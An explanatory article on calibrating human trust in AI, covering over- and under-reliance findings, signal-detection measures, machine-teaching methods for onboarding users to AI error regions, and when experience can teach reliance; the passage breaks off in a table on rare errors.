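# Onboarding, performance feedback and training to calibrate trust in AI

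## What this training tries to change

Training to calibrate trust in AI helps people judge when to act on an AI system's output and when to set it aside. A radiologist needs that judgement when software marks suspicious spots on a scan, as does an office worker who asks a chatbot for a figure or a driver whose car steers itself on the motorway. These systems are right most of the time, and their wrong outputs often look no different from right ones, so people both accept wrong answers and reject right ones. Teachers, employers and researchers have tried to reduce both mistakes with tutorials, feedback, practice and general courses on AI.

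### The terms

Reliance means acting on an AI's output, such as changing a diagnosis because of it, and can be observed directly. Trust is an attitude that often accompanies reliance, but people also rely on AI for other reasons, including saving time and reducing workload (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*). A clerk with ten minutes left, for example, may paste in a figure that she does not much trust. Training can therefore change people's answers on a trust questionnaire without changing their behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on the right outputs.

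Over-reliance is accepting the AI's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Older writing on autopilots and industrial control, such as Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), calls roughly the same errors misuse and disuse. Lee and See also point out that reliance is often a matter of degree, since a person can use part of an output or check it lightly, but most experiments only let people accept or reject it.

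Drawing on work from the 1980s, *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) defines calibrated trust as an exact correspondence between a person's trust and the system's actual performance. The definition doesn't specify whether the two must match on average or in each case. The stricter sense matters here, meaning that trust rises where the system is reliable and falls where it is not.

To do that, a person needs a mental model, an idea of when the AI will be right. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) discuss an account of trust in machines in which an accurate mental model comes first, because it lets an operator understand and predict what the system will do. The model need not be complete, and a few rough but correct expectations can be enough. Lee and See argue that trust guides people when a full understanding is impractical, and nobody fully understands a large language model.

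The most useful expectations concern error regions, which are describable sets of cases in which the AI is wrong much more often than elsewhere. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a screening tool trained on data from a dengue outbreak, which later reports dengue too often and influenza or the common cold too rarely. A nurse who knows this can mostly trust the tool when it reports influenza and double-check whenever it reports dengue.

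### How common the mistakes are

Over-reliance on AI is widespread by people's own account. In Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, 66% reported relying on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% reported mistakes in their work due to AI. Yet most people know that AI makes mistakes. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. They found that 70% thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and about three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they checked its output at least some of the time. The two surveys' findings are probably compatible, since people who check some AI output can still rely on other output without checking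 it.

Experiments give a firmer measure of overreliance because the researchers decide which answers are wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles and an optional chatbot with hidden instructions to answer some of them wrongly. People who consulted it followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its faulty ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people who got no feedback sided with a consistently wrong assistant 48% of the time. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that access to mostly wrong advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers and raised confidence. The error rates in such studies are artificial, so the results show how people respond to wrong answers but not how often a current system would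 give them.

People also rely on AI too little. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews. When a person's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, the person switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time. One likely reason for the contrast with the chatbot study is that these people had already formed their own view and tended to stick to it. Advice to trust AI less would suit the puzzle-solvers but would make the diagnosticians' under-reliance worse.

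### Why the target is discrimination

Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases, and a user accepts 90% of its answers whether they are right or wrong. The user accepts 18 of the 20 wrong answers and rejects 8 of the 80 right ones. The user could then take one of two lessons. The first makes the user equally warier of all answers, so acceptance falls to 70%. The second lowers acceptance of wrong answers to 50% and leaves acceptance of right answers at 90%. The last column below assumes a yes-or-no task, in which rejecting the AI's answer means giving the opposite one.

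| User | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Final decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any lesson | 18 | 8 | 74 |
| After a lesson in general wariness | 14 | 24 | 62 |
| After a lesson in telling right from wrong | 10 | 8 | 82 |

General wariness does cut over-reliance, from 18 cases to 14. It also triples under-reliance, and the user ends up much worse off.

Suppose the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, and the user accepts a share *h* of its right answers and a share *f* of its wrong ones. In a yes-or-no task, the share of correct final decisions is *ph* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). If the user cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, *h* equals *f*, and with *p* at 0.8 the formula becomes 0.2 + 0.6*h*. This is highest when the user accepts everything, which gives 0.8, the same accuracy as the AI alone. Knowing the AI's average accuracy does not raise this limit.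 A user who has learned that the AI is right 80% of the time, and so accepts a random 80% of its answers, decides correctly in only 68% of cases.

A user does better than the AI alone only if their rejections catch more errors than they create, which means (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) must exceed *p*(1 − *h*). If the AI is right 80% of the time, the user has to reject wrong answers at more than four times the rate of right ones. The user in the table's bottom row rejects them at five times the rate (50% against 10%) and gains two cases. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the ratio has to exceed nineteen. A more accurate AI is therefore harder to improve on by rejecting its answers, though the remaining errors may still be worth catching when one of them can kill a patient.

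Error regions make the skill teachable. Suppose the AI is right on only 10 of 25 cases of a recognisable type, and on 70 of the other 75. A user who learns to spot the type, rejects the AI's answers there and accepts them everywhere else gets 85 of the 100 cases right without being able to judge any single answer on its merits. If the AI were right on 15 of those 25, rejecting all its answers there would get fewer cases right than accepting them, so the sensible lesson would be to stop and check.

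Berger and colleagues express the same distinction in signal detection theory, which uses two numbers to describe how a person handles advice. Discrimination, *d*′ = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*), measures how well they separate right advice from wrong. Bias, *c* = −½[*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)], measures how readily they accept advice in general, and is negative for people who lean towards accepting it. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. In the worked example, general wariness raises *c* from −1.28 to −0.52 and leaves *d*′ at zero. The lesson in telling right advice from wrong raises *d*′ to 1.28.

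In practice, an intervention can change only the bias, people's overall tendency to accept advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with an AI that was right 75% of the time, a richer display of its advice raised acceptance of correct advice from 67.8% to 77.4% and lowered the rate at which people overrode wrong advice from 43.8% to 35.4%. People made more correct decisions overall because they accepted more advice from a system that was usually right, but they were no better at telling when it was wrong.

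### Ways of teaching it

Researchers have tried roughly six kinds of teaching.

- In an onboarding tutorial, people learn where a particular system tends to fail before they start to use it, often from sample cases or short written rules.
- With outcome feedback, a person finds out the right answer after each decision, and so whether they and the AI were right.
- A track record gives people a summary of how often the AI, the user or both have been right so far.
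- Self-confidence calibration works on the other half of the comparison, by bringing people's confidence in their own answers into line with how often those answers are right.
- Practice with failures puts drivers, pilots or other operators in front of automation that breaks down, usually in a simulator, so that they learn to notice and take over.
- General AI literacy training covers how AI systems work and go wrong, without tying the lesson to one system's error regions.

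People also learn how far to trust an AI from everyday use. They learn better in "kind" settings, where feedback is prompt, complete and representative, than in "wicked" ones, where it is late, missing or misleading.

Berger and colleagues propose an alternative to training that removes the need to tell good AI advice from bad. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides when they disagree. On their ten datasets, this was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. It needs the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, which many workplaces could not afford.

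### Yardsticks of success

The simplest way to measure calibration is to record how often people accept the AI's advice when it is right and how often they accept it when it is wrong. Studies need both rates, because a study that counted only accepted errors would rate the lesson in general wariness above as a success. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance and only 8 measured under-reliance.

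Acceptance rates have a weakness of their own. If a person had already settled on the answer that the AI then gives, nobody can tell whether they relied on it or just agreed. Many experiments therefore ask for an answer before showing the advice and another one after it, and look only at cases where the two parties started out at odds. Two ratios come out of this:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switches to the AI's answer.
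- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person holds firm.

RAIR and RSR both equal 1 for an ideal user. The 34% in Berger and colleagues' data is in effect a RAIR of 0.34. The matching RSR was 0.80, so people resisted bad advice well largely because they resisted advice in general. Counts of over-reliance also differ between studies because some include every wrong answer the person ends up sharing with the AI, while others include only those the person switched to after seeing the AI's advice.

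The most demanding measure is team accuracy, meaning whether a person with an AI does better than the better of the two alone. Usually they do not. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined more than 100 experiments, mostly with older, non-generative AI. On average, the teams scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better partner. Teams gained where people were better than the AI and lost where the AI was better, as expected from the algebra, because a weaker judge's vetoes introduce more errors than they prevent.

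*AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same three researchers, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to search for studies, screen them and extract the data. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The 0.35 figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, since few experiments also test the AI alone, and results varied so much between studies that the average predicts little about any particular job. Still, the earlier analysis found the same pattern in an almost entirely separate set of studies. A training study that compares trained users only with untrained ones can find a real gain without showing whether the organisation would have done better to let the AI decide.

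### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can use theory to work out which examples would teach a given learner fastest, or what a given kind of feedback could reveal in principle. These conclusions hold for learners who fit the model's assumptions, and people may not.

Online experiments assign people at random to a lesson or to none, so researchers can tell whether the lesson caused a change, but the conditions are less realistic than everyday use of AI. In 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, the participants were novices. In 7 the AI was simulated, and most experiments looked at one-off encounters on tasks with a single correct answer. In simulators, researchers can stage dangerous failures and time responses to the second, but participants know that no one will get hurt. Studies with students and lay users test general lessons on people who will go on to use many different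 systems, but people who score better on a quiz about AI may still accept as many wrong answers from it.

Trials with physicians and consultants study people whose decisions have real consequences. Because professionals' time is expensive, these trials tend to be small or short, and many use written cases instead of real patients and clients. Interviews, surveys and records from deployed tools are closest to daily work. They can uncover needs and habits that experimenters didn't think to test, but they rarely establish causes, and people's own reports of careful checking may be unreliable.

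Most of these studies measure the effect on the same day, with the same system and the same kind of case. Tests of transfer check whether a lesson carries over to new cases, tasks or systems, and tests of persistence check whether people still use it weeks later. Developers replace their models every few months, so a tutorial on where one version makes errors may be wrong about the next.

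## Theory: choosing which AI errors to show a learner

An onboarding tutorial has room for perhaps ten or twenty cases, while the developer may have tested the AI on thousands. Typical cases, dramatic failures and a random sample would each give the user a different idea of when the AI will be right. Machine teaching, a branch of computer science, treats the choice as the mathematical problem of finding the smallest or best set of examples for teaching a given lesson to a given learner.

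### Teaching a concept

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, worked out how few labelled examples a helpful teacher needs. In their set-up the learner has a list *C* of possible rules, each of which sorts every case into yes or no, and one of the rules is true. A teaching sequence is a list of labelled examples that fits the true rule and no other. The teaching dimension is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for whichever rule is hardest to teach:

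TD(*C*) = max over rules *c* in *C* of [length of the shortest teaching sequence for *c*]

The sequence must work for any learner who discards the rules that don't fit the examples. Otherwise, teacher and learner could cheat by agreeing on a code, such as showing the seventh case to mean that the seventh rule is true.

A teacher who chooses examples well can greatly reduce the number a learner needs. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, describe a learner trying to find a cut-off on a scale from 0 to 1, to within 0.001. A learner who sees random labelled points needs about 1,000. A learner who can choose which points to ask about needs about 10, because each answer halves the remaining interval. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs to show only two points, one just below it and one just above.

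Showing a user that an AI is reliable can take many more examples than showing a weakness. Goldman and Kearns describe a list of rules that illustrates why. Under one rule, the answer is yes in every case. Each of the others has a single exception, and there is one such rule for every case. Their example predates modern AI but applies to it too. Suppose a user believes that an AI is either reliable on all of 20 topics or bad at exactly one. If it is bad at one, a single failure is enough to show which. If it is reliable on all of them, the teacher has to show a success on every topic, since any topic left out might be the bad one.

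Real people don't reason so strictly, and may conclude that an AI is reliable after three good answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore write the problem with an explicit model of the learner:

minimise TeachingRisk(*θ̂*) + *η* × TeachingCost(*D*), where *θ̂* = Learner(*D*)

Here *D* is the set of examples, *θ̂* is what the learner concludes from them, and *η* sets how much the teacher cares about keeping the lesson short. To choose *D* well, the teacher has to know how the learner draws conclusions from examples. Suppose a teacher wants to convey that *y* equals *x*, and the learner shrinks every estimate towards zero. In one version, a learner who sees the true point (1, 1) concludes that the slope is ½. To teach the right slope, the teacher has to show the false point (1, 2). Zhu and colleagues note that lying to students in this way may raise ethical questions.

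A lesson about an AI's errors differs from a lesson about a concept in three ways. First, it must teach whether the user or the AI would do better on a case, because the user may also be wrong where the AI is wrong. Two radiologists with different strengths therefore need different lessons about the same software. Second, users already have habits, and a lesson that confirms a good habit wastes their time. Third, nobody knows the full rule for when to rely on the AI in advance. The author of a tutorial has only a batch of cases with known answers and must guess how the pattern extends to others.

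### The rejector model

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, built a machine-teaching method for this problem. They represent the user's mental model as a "rejector", a rule that decides for each case whether to let the AI answer (*r* = 1) or to answer without it (*r* = 0). The rejector has two parts. One is a prior, *g*₀, which stands for the user's habits before any lesson, such as using the AI whenever the user feels likely to be wrong. The other comes from the lesson. Each taught example *zᵢ* carries a piece of advice *rᵢ* and a boundary *γᵢ*, and the user applies the advice to any new case that is similar enough to the example:

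*r*(*z*) = the vote of all taught examples with *K*(*z*, *zᵢ*) > *γᵢ*, if there are any; otherwise *g*₀(*z*)

*K* measures how similar two cases seem to the user. When several taught examples cover a case, the more similar ones get more weight in the vote. Mozannar and colleagues chose this form because research in cognitive science suggests that people often decide by recalling similar past cases.

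The teacher then labels every case in a test set with the best action. The label is "use the AI" if the user's expected loss on the case is at least as large as the AI's, and "answer yourself" otherwise. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, the comparison is between error rates. The teacher needs to know how often the user is wrong on such cases, but not what the user would answer.

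Finally, a greedy algorithm picks the examples one at a time. It tries every case as the next example, with every possible boundary, and calculates how many mistakes a user who had learned that lesson would make on the whole test set. It adds the combination that leads to the fewest mistakes, then repeats until the lesson is full. A consistency constraint limits how far each region can spread by requiring that at least a share *α* of the cases inside it have the same best action as the example. With *α* = 1, every case in the region must have the same best action.

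### A small example by hand

Suppose a user checks ten road photos for a traffic light with an AI's help. The photos were taken hourly from noon to 21:00, and the user considers photos similar when they were taken at around the same time. Low sun causes the AI to make mistakes from 15:00 to 18:00. For simplicity, either the user or the AI is right about each photo, but never both. Before any lesson, the user relies on the AI by day and in full darkness, but not at dusk. A cross marks a mistake.

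| Photo | Who is right | Untaught user relies on | After the 16:00 example | After the 20:00 example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| 13:00 | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| 14:00 | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| 15:00 | User | AI ✗ | Self | Self |
| 16:00 | User | AI ✗ | Self | Self |
| 17:00 | User | AI ✗ | Self | Self |
| 18:00 | User | Self | Self | Self |
| 19:00 | AI | Self ✗ | Self ✗ | AI |
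| 20:00 | AI | Self ✗ | Self ✗ | AI |
| 21:00 | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Mistakes | | 5 | 2 | 0 |

With *α* = 1, each example gets the widest region that contains no exceptions. The 13:00 photo covers 12:00 to 14:00 and corrects nothing, because the user already relies on the AI there. The 17:00 photo covers 16:00 to 18:00 and corrects two mistakes. The 16:00 photo covers 15:00 to 17:00 and corrects three, so the algorithm picks it and pairs it with the advice "answer yourself".

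In the next round the 17:00 photo is worth nothing, because the user now gets its neighbours right. The best remaining choice is the 20:00 photo, which covers 19:00 to 21:00 and corrects the last two mistakes. (The 21:00 photo would do equally well.)

A looser constraint would let the 16:00 region extend from 14:00 to 18:00, since four of those five photos have the same best action. The user would still correct three mistakes but would now get the 14:00 photo wrong, for a net gain of two.

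To show where a region ends, the tutorial gives the user two cases, one just inside the boundary and one just outside it with the opposite advice. For the 16:00 example, these could be the photos from 15:00 and 14:00.

### The guarantee

A greedy method can miss the best combination, because it never reconsiders an early choice. Mozannar and colleagues proved a limit on how much this can cost:

*L*(greedy set) ≤ (1 − 1/*e*) × *L*(best set) + (1/*e*) × *L*(no lesson)

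*L* is the number of mistakes, *e* is about 2.718, and both sets contain the same number of examples. Suppose a user would make 30 mistakes without teaching and 10 after seeing the best set. After seeing the greedy set, the user would make at most 0.632 × 10 + 0.368 × 30, or about 17.4 mistakes. The greedy method always achieves at least 63% of the improvement that the best set would bring.

The proof uses diminishing returns, which the 17:00 photo illustrates. An example never corrects more mistakes when added later than it would have earlier. Suppose the best set of *m* examples removes *G* more mistakes than the greedy set has removed so far. At least one of those *m* examples must then remove *G*/*m* or more mistakes when added to the greedy set, and the greedy choice removes at least as many. Each round therefore leaves at most (1 − 1/*m*) of the gap, so after *m* rounds less than 1/*e*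 of the original gap remains.

The guarantee holds only for *α* = 1, because then a new example never makes any decision worse and overlapping examples never give conflicting advice. It also assumes that the user understands each region exactly as intended. It covers mistakes only on the cases from which the teacher picked the examples, not on new ones.

Finding the smallest teaching set that meets a chosen error target is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance in reasonable time. Mozannar and colleagues proved this for a version in which the teacher picks examples from one set of cases and measures mistakes on another. They showed that a fast method for this problem would also quickly solve set cover, the problem of covering a collection of items with as few of the given groups as possible. Goldman and Kearns had already found that choosing the shortest teaching sequence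 for a concept amounts to set cover.

### Results with simulated learners

Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, which are programs built to follow the rejector model. The simulated users answered questions about short Wikipedia passages, sorted by subject into 15 groups. The AI and the simulated user each had a randomly drawn error rate for every group. In the runs below, the user tended to be more accurate than the AI but relied on it too much. The figures show how far the user's accuracy, after a lesson of 30 examples, fell below that of an oracle that always picks whichever of the two has the lower error rate.

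| Condition | Gap to the oracle (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Teacher has full information | 6.4 |
| Teacher doesn't know the user's prior habits | 6.9 |
| User misjudges the size of the regions | 9.7 |
| Teacher doesn't know the user's own error pattern | 13.5 |
| Teacher knows neither, and user misjudges the regions | 15.1 |
| No lesson, prior habits only | 16.7 |
| User never uses the AI | 19.8 |

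A fully informed teacher closed about 10 points of the 16.7-point gap. The user's habits hardly mattered, but a teacher who didn't know where the user went wrong closed only about 3 points, with a spread of about 5. But the teacher's estimate of the user's error rate in each group could be off by as much as 25 percentage points with no noticeable loss. These runs used the algorithm without the consistency constraint, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

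Another simulation compared ways of picking examples. A simulated user named the objects in small photographs with help from a real image classifier that was right about 90% of the time. Without help, the user was perfect on six of the ten kinds of object and guessed on the rest. Four examples from the greedy method raised the user's accuracy from 91.0% to 96.3%, while four examples chosen only for being typical raised it to 94.6%. With 14 examples, both methods reached 96.5%. Careful selection mattered mostly when the lesson was short, as workplace lessons usually are.

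Real people may not learn as these simulated users do.

### IntegrAI: rules in words

In a user study of the 2021 method, only half of the participants worked out the right rule from the examples they were shown. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, responded with IntegrAI, a method that finds the regions and also writes the rules.

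IntegrAI starts from data about people. One group of users does the task with the AI and no training, which reveals their habits, and the researchers also record answers that people give without the AI. The method then looks for regions with a high gain, defined as the loss under users' existing habits minus the loss if they followed a new rule there:

*G* = Σ over cases in the region of [loss with current habits − loss with the new rule]

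A region in which the AI is hopeless has no gain if users already ignore it there.

To search for regions, IntegrAI converts each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar cases near each other. For photos it uses CLIP, which puts images and text in the same space, so a cluster of photos is likely to match some phrase. A region is a neighbourhood with a centre, a radius and weights that let some dimensions count more than others. The algorithm adjusts all three step by step to increase the gain, once for the rule "use the AI" and once for "ignore it", and keeps the better result. It then repeats the process to find the next region.

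Each region also has to be worth teaching. Very small regions are rarely useful to a user, and very large ones are hard to sum up in a sentence, so in one set of tests each region had to contain between 1% and 20% of the cases. At least 80% of the cases in a region also had to share the same best action, and the region's gain had to reach a minimum.

A language model then describes each region. It receives 15 cases from inside the region and 5 from outside, and writes a summary that separates them. The algorithm next looks for counterexamples: the outside case that best fits the summary, and the inside case that fits it worst. It adds both to the lists, and the model writes a new summary. One region consisted of photos of empty highways at night. The first description mentioned the highway, the night and the weather but not the lack of traffic, because the captions mentioned cars only when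 there were some. The search found an outside photo of a busy city street at night, and after two rounds the description specified an uncongested highway.

Tests without live users gave mixed results. Mozannar and colleagues calculated how often a person would err if they followed ten learned rules exactly. On road photos, the error rate was 17.8% with IntegrAI and about 19% with three rival methods. A standard clustering technique matched IntegrAI on exam questions and did marginally better on judging the tone of short texts.

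The researchers also planted artificial strengths and weaknesses in simulated data to see whether IntegrAI would find them. On an index where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means a perfect match, IntegrAI scored between 0.02 and 0.17, and rival methods mostly scored lower. Rules can evidently reduce errors without matching the true boundaries of the AI's weaknesses, but they would give a user who wants to understand the AI only an imprecise idea of it.

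The descriptions scored about 66 to 68 on a 100-point scale of similarity to the correct answer, compared with 44 for an earlier tool. Most of that improvement came without the counterexamples, since a version that saw only cases from inside the region scored 65, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Seeing cases from outside the region sometimes helped, for example by changing a description from "fruit" to "apple".

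### Do language models have teachable error regions?

Both methods need an AI whose errors cluster in ways that people can recognise, which isn't always the case. In 2021, Mozannar and colleagues sorted the errors of a leading model for their question-answering task by topic, passage length, question type and other features, and found only a few small weak spots. They therefore ran their user study with a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others.

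Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for such regions in language models from 2023 and 2024. For each group of questions, they measured coverage, the share of all the model's errors that fall in the group, and the error ratio, the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. They counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model was wrong at least one time in three.

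On a set of school maths problems sorted by 49 skills, GPT-3.5-turbo had five such groups, which covered 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%. A user taught about that group would still have had no warning of almost nine tenths of GPT-4o's errors. Sorting the problems another way might have captured more of the errors.

The 0.5 threshold doesn't account for the user's own ability. At an error ratio of 0.5, the AI is still right two thirds of the time, so the rule "don't use the AI here" helps only people who are right more often than that. The rejector model and IntegrAI avoid this problem because they compare the AI with the user on each case.

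Finding the regions automatically is also difficult. Stringham and colleagues gave several methods the models' wrong answers and scored how well their descriptions matched the known weak groups, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). IntegrAI's average never exceeded 3.25. Simply asking GPT-4o to describe what the wrong answers had in common scored higher in most cases, often close to 4. The difference matters to a learner because descriptions that scored 3 often left out key details and were sometimes misleading.

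Newer tools search for failures instead of sorting the results of a fixed test. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write new questions, checks the answers with web searches and code, and steers the search towards questions that the target model gets wrong. Some steps jump to unexplored topics, and others vary a question that has already caused a failure. The tool then groups the failures by kind of mistake as well as subject. To describe each group, a language model compares typical and borderline failures with similar questions that the target model got right, much as IntegrAI uses counterexamples.

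For DeepSeek-V3.2, a recent open model, the search found ten groups of failures, while existing tests had found four. Across five models, however, between 32% and 51% of the failures did not fit into any group, and a tutorial on error regions would not prepare users for those. Because the tool deliberately searches for failures, its failure rates also don't show how often a model will fail on users' ordinary questions.

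*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) describes a program that learns by trial and error to ask questions about images that models answer incorrectly. It found 126 failures, while the best alternative found 109. Its questions grew more complex during training, which probably made them less like what most users ask. *TRUE* (2026) presents a method that compares a model's faulty reasoning with a correct solution, identifies the step where they diverge, and estimates how much each type of fault contributes to wrong answers. A teacher could use these estimates to decide which weakness to cover first.

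These tools mainly serve developers and evaluators. To use their output for onboarding, a teacher would still need to know how often each failure occurs in the users' own work and whether the users would do better than the AI in those cases.

### How far the assumptions hold

The 2021 method assumes that users are experts whose ability stays the same. That may suit a senior radiologist, but a trainee who sees the right answers during a tutorial also learns the task, and should then hand fewer cases to the AI. Ability also differs between people. In the road-photo example, a user who reads night scenes as well as the AI gains nothing from the 20:00 lesson. Zhu and colleagues point out that one set of examples generally can't teach a varied class perfectly, so the teacher has to aim at the average student or the weakest one. IntegrAI's road-photo lessons came from the pooled data of 25 people,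 so they suit an average user.

Both methods require the teacher to predict which new cases will remind the user of a taught one, and they use embeddings as a stand-in for human judgement of similarity. If the user in the example sorted photos by type of road instead of time of day, they would apply the 16:00 lesson to the wrong photos. Written descriptions don't remove the difficulty, because users still have to match each case to a description. When Stringham and colleagues taught 20 people about a model's weaknesses, participants sometimes applied descriptions to questions that didn't clearly fit them. On questions about moral scenarios, their accuracy at predicting the model's failures fell from 64% to 12%, although the test had only a question or two on each subject. The rejector model also leaves out forgetting and the order of the examples, and Zhu and colleagues note that people are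 sensitive to order.

**A fixed AI.** The 2021 method also assumes that the AI never changes. Huang and colleagues compared successive generations of GPT and Mistral models and found that failures shrank from broad areas to fewer, narrower clusters in specialist subjects, such as the hyperfine splitting of atomic energy levels. Few users would benefit from a lesson on such failures. Huang and colleagues also showed that developers can reduce the failures the search finds by training the model on them, so the weaknesses easiest to describe to users may be the first to disappear.

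Searching again after each update would be cheap, at under ten cents per test question, but getting users to drop the old rules may be harder. In the rejector model, taught examples only accumulate, so a user who learned to distrust the AI on some type of case keeps distrusting it after the developer fixes the fault.

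## Theory: when experience can and cannot teach

Most people who use AI never get a tutorial on its errors. They build their mental model of it by using it, some for thousands of hours. Psychologists studied what experience can teach long before modern AI, because they wanted to know when to trust a professional's intuition.

### Kind and wicked environments

In the early twentieth century, a New York doctor became known for diagnosing typhoid fever in its earliest stages. He felt patients' tongues and predicted the disease, and he was always right because his hands carried the infection from one patient to the next. The psychologist Robin Hogarth used this story in *Educating Intuition* (2001) to introduce "wicked" learning environments, in which feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In "kind" environments, feedback is plentiful and accurate and links each outcome to the judgement behind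 it. People learn in both, but Hogarth warned in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* (2002) that wicked environments can make them confident in quite inaccurate responses.

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) made the distinction more precise by separating the setting where people gather experience from the setting where they apply it. The environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches, apart from random noise, and wicked if it differs systematically. The paper's example is a manager who learns from past recruits how well a test predicts performance at work. Someone learning when to rely on an AI has a version of each of the manager's problems.

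| Mismatch | The manager | The AI user |
|---|---|---|
| Missing cases | Never sees how rejected candidates would have performed | Never learns whether applicants the AI rejected would have repaid a loan |
| Changed cases | Doesn't notice that the best graduates no longer apply | Doesn't notice that the developer has replaced the model |
| Altered outcomes | Gives the chosen candidates the best mentors, so the test looks better than it is | Gives extra care to patients the AI flags, so its correct warnings look like false alarms |
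| Irrelevant cue | Judges candidates by their looks | Judges answers by how fluent they sound |

A user with a small sample can wait for more cases, but more cases may not correct a systematic mismatch. For example, the typhoid doctor would have become more confident with every patient.

### Two conditions for trustworthy intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgement is flawed, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose intuition was impressively good. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have practised for a long time with quick, clear feedback. An experienced fire commander's sense that a building is about to collapse can meet both conditions. A trader's sense that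 a share will rise fails the first, because if public information predicted the rise, the price would already reflect it.

People can learn from experience when to rely on an AI only if its errors follow a pattern. If an AI errs at random in 5% of cases, practice can teach users only that average rate, because no cue distinguishes the cases it gets wrong. Even where there are cues, knowing the subject well does not guarantee that someone can spot the AI's errors. Kahneman and Klein describe "fractionated expertise", in which professionals are expert in some of their tasks but not in others. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A radiologist may likewise read scans very well and still have little idea which ones the software misreads.

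An AI's stated confidence is one of several cues that might reveal its errors, and each can mislead. *Learning to Trust* (2026) describes an experiment in which people learned from feedback how much to trust that confidence. When the AI was overconfident, people adjusted their trust more after its errors than after its successes, with estimated learning rates of 0.46 and 0.29. People therefore seem able to give more weight to the most informative outcomes.

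Task difficulty is another possible cue. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which people judged a model less accurate when it failed on tasks described as easy than when it failed on tasks described as difficult. This makes sense if the same tasks are hard for AI and for people, but a language model can solve a hard equation and then miscount the words in a sentence.

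Generative AI can also make feedback ambiguous. *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab* (2026) reports that when a system produced irrelevant replies, or images that did not match a user's scribbles, people wondered whether they had expressed themselves badly or the system had misunderstood. Text prompts gave more consistent results.

People who learn only from use can miss even a simple error region. The AI in the dengue example has the simple weakness of reporting dengue too often. Yet when von Felten and colleagues had 46 people use such a tool, its skewed advice disrupted their ability to rely on it appropriately. With a version trained on balanced data, their reliance became more appropriate over time.

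Jones and colleagues found that people who were never told the right answers were persuaded as easily by an assistant that had always been wrong as by one that had always been right. Most research on people working with AI hasn't told them the right answers either. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 studies behind Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only 10 studies gave any feedback on outcomes.

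People and AI together scored 0.12 standard deviations above the better of the two alone in conditions with feedback, and 0.17 below in conditions without it. Both estimates are compatible with zero, and no study compared groups with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap. Still, the usual finding that people add little to an AI comes mostly from settings where they had almost no chance to learn.

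### The arithmetic of rare errors

Suppose a user does learn the right answer every time, and the AI makes mistakes at a rate *e*, independently from case to case. The chance of seeing no mistake in *n* uses is then (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

| AI's error rate | Chance of seeing no error in 20 uses | Uses needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
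| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

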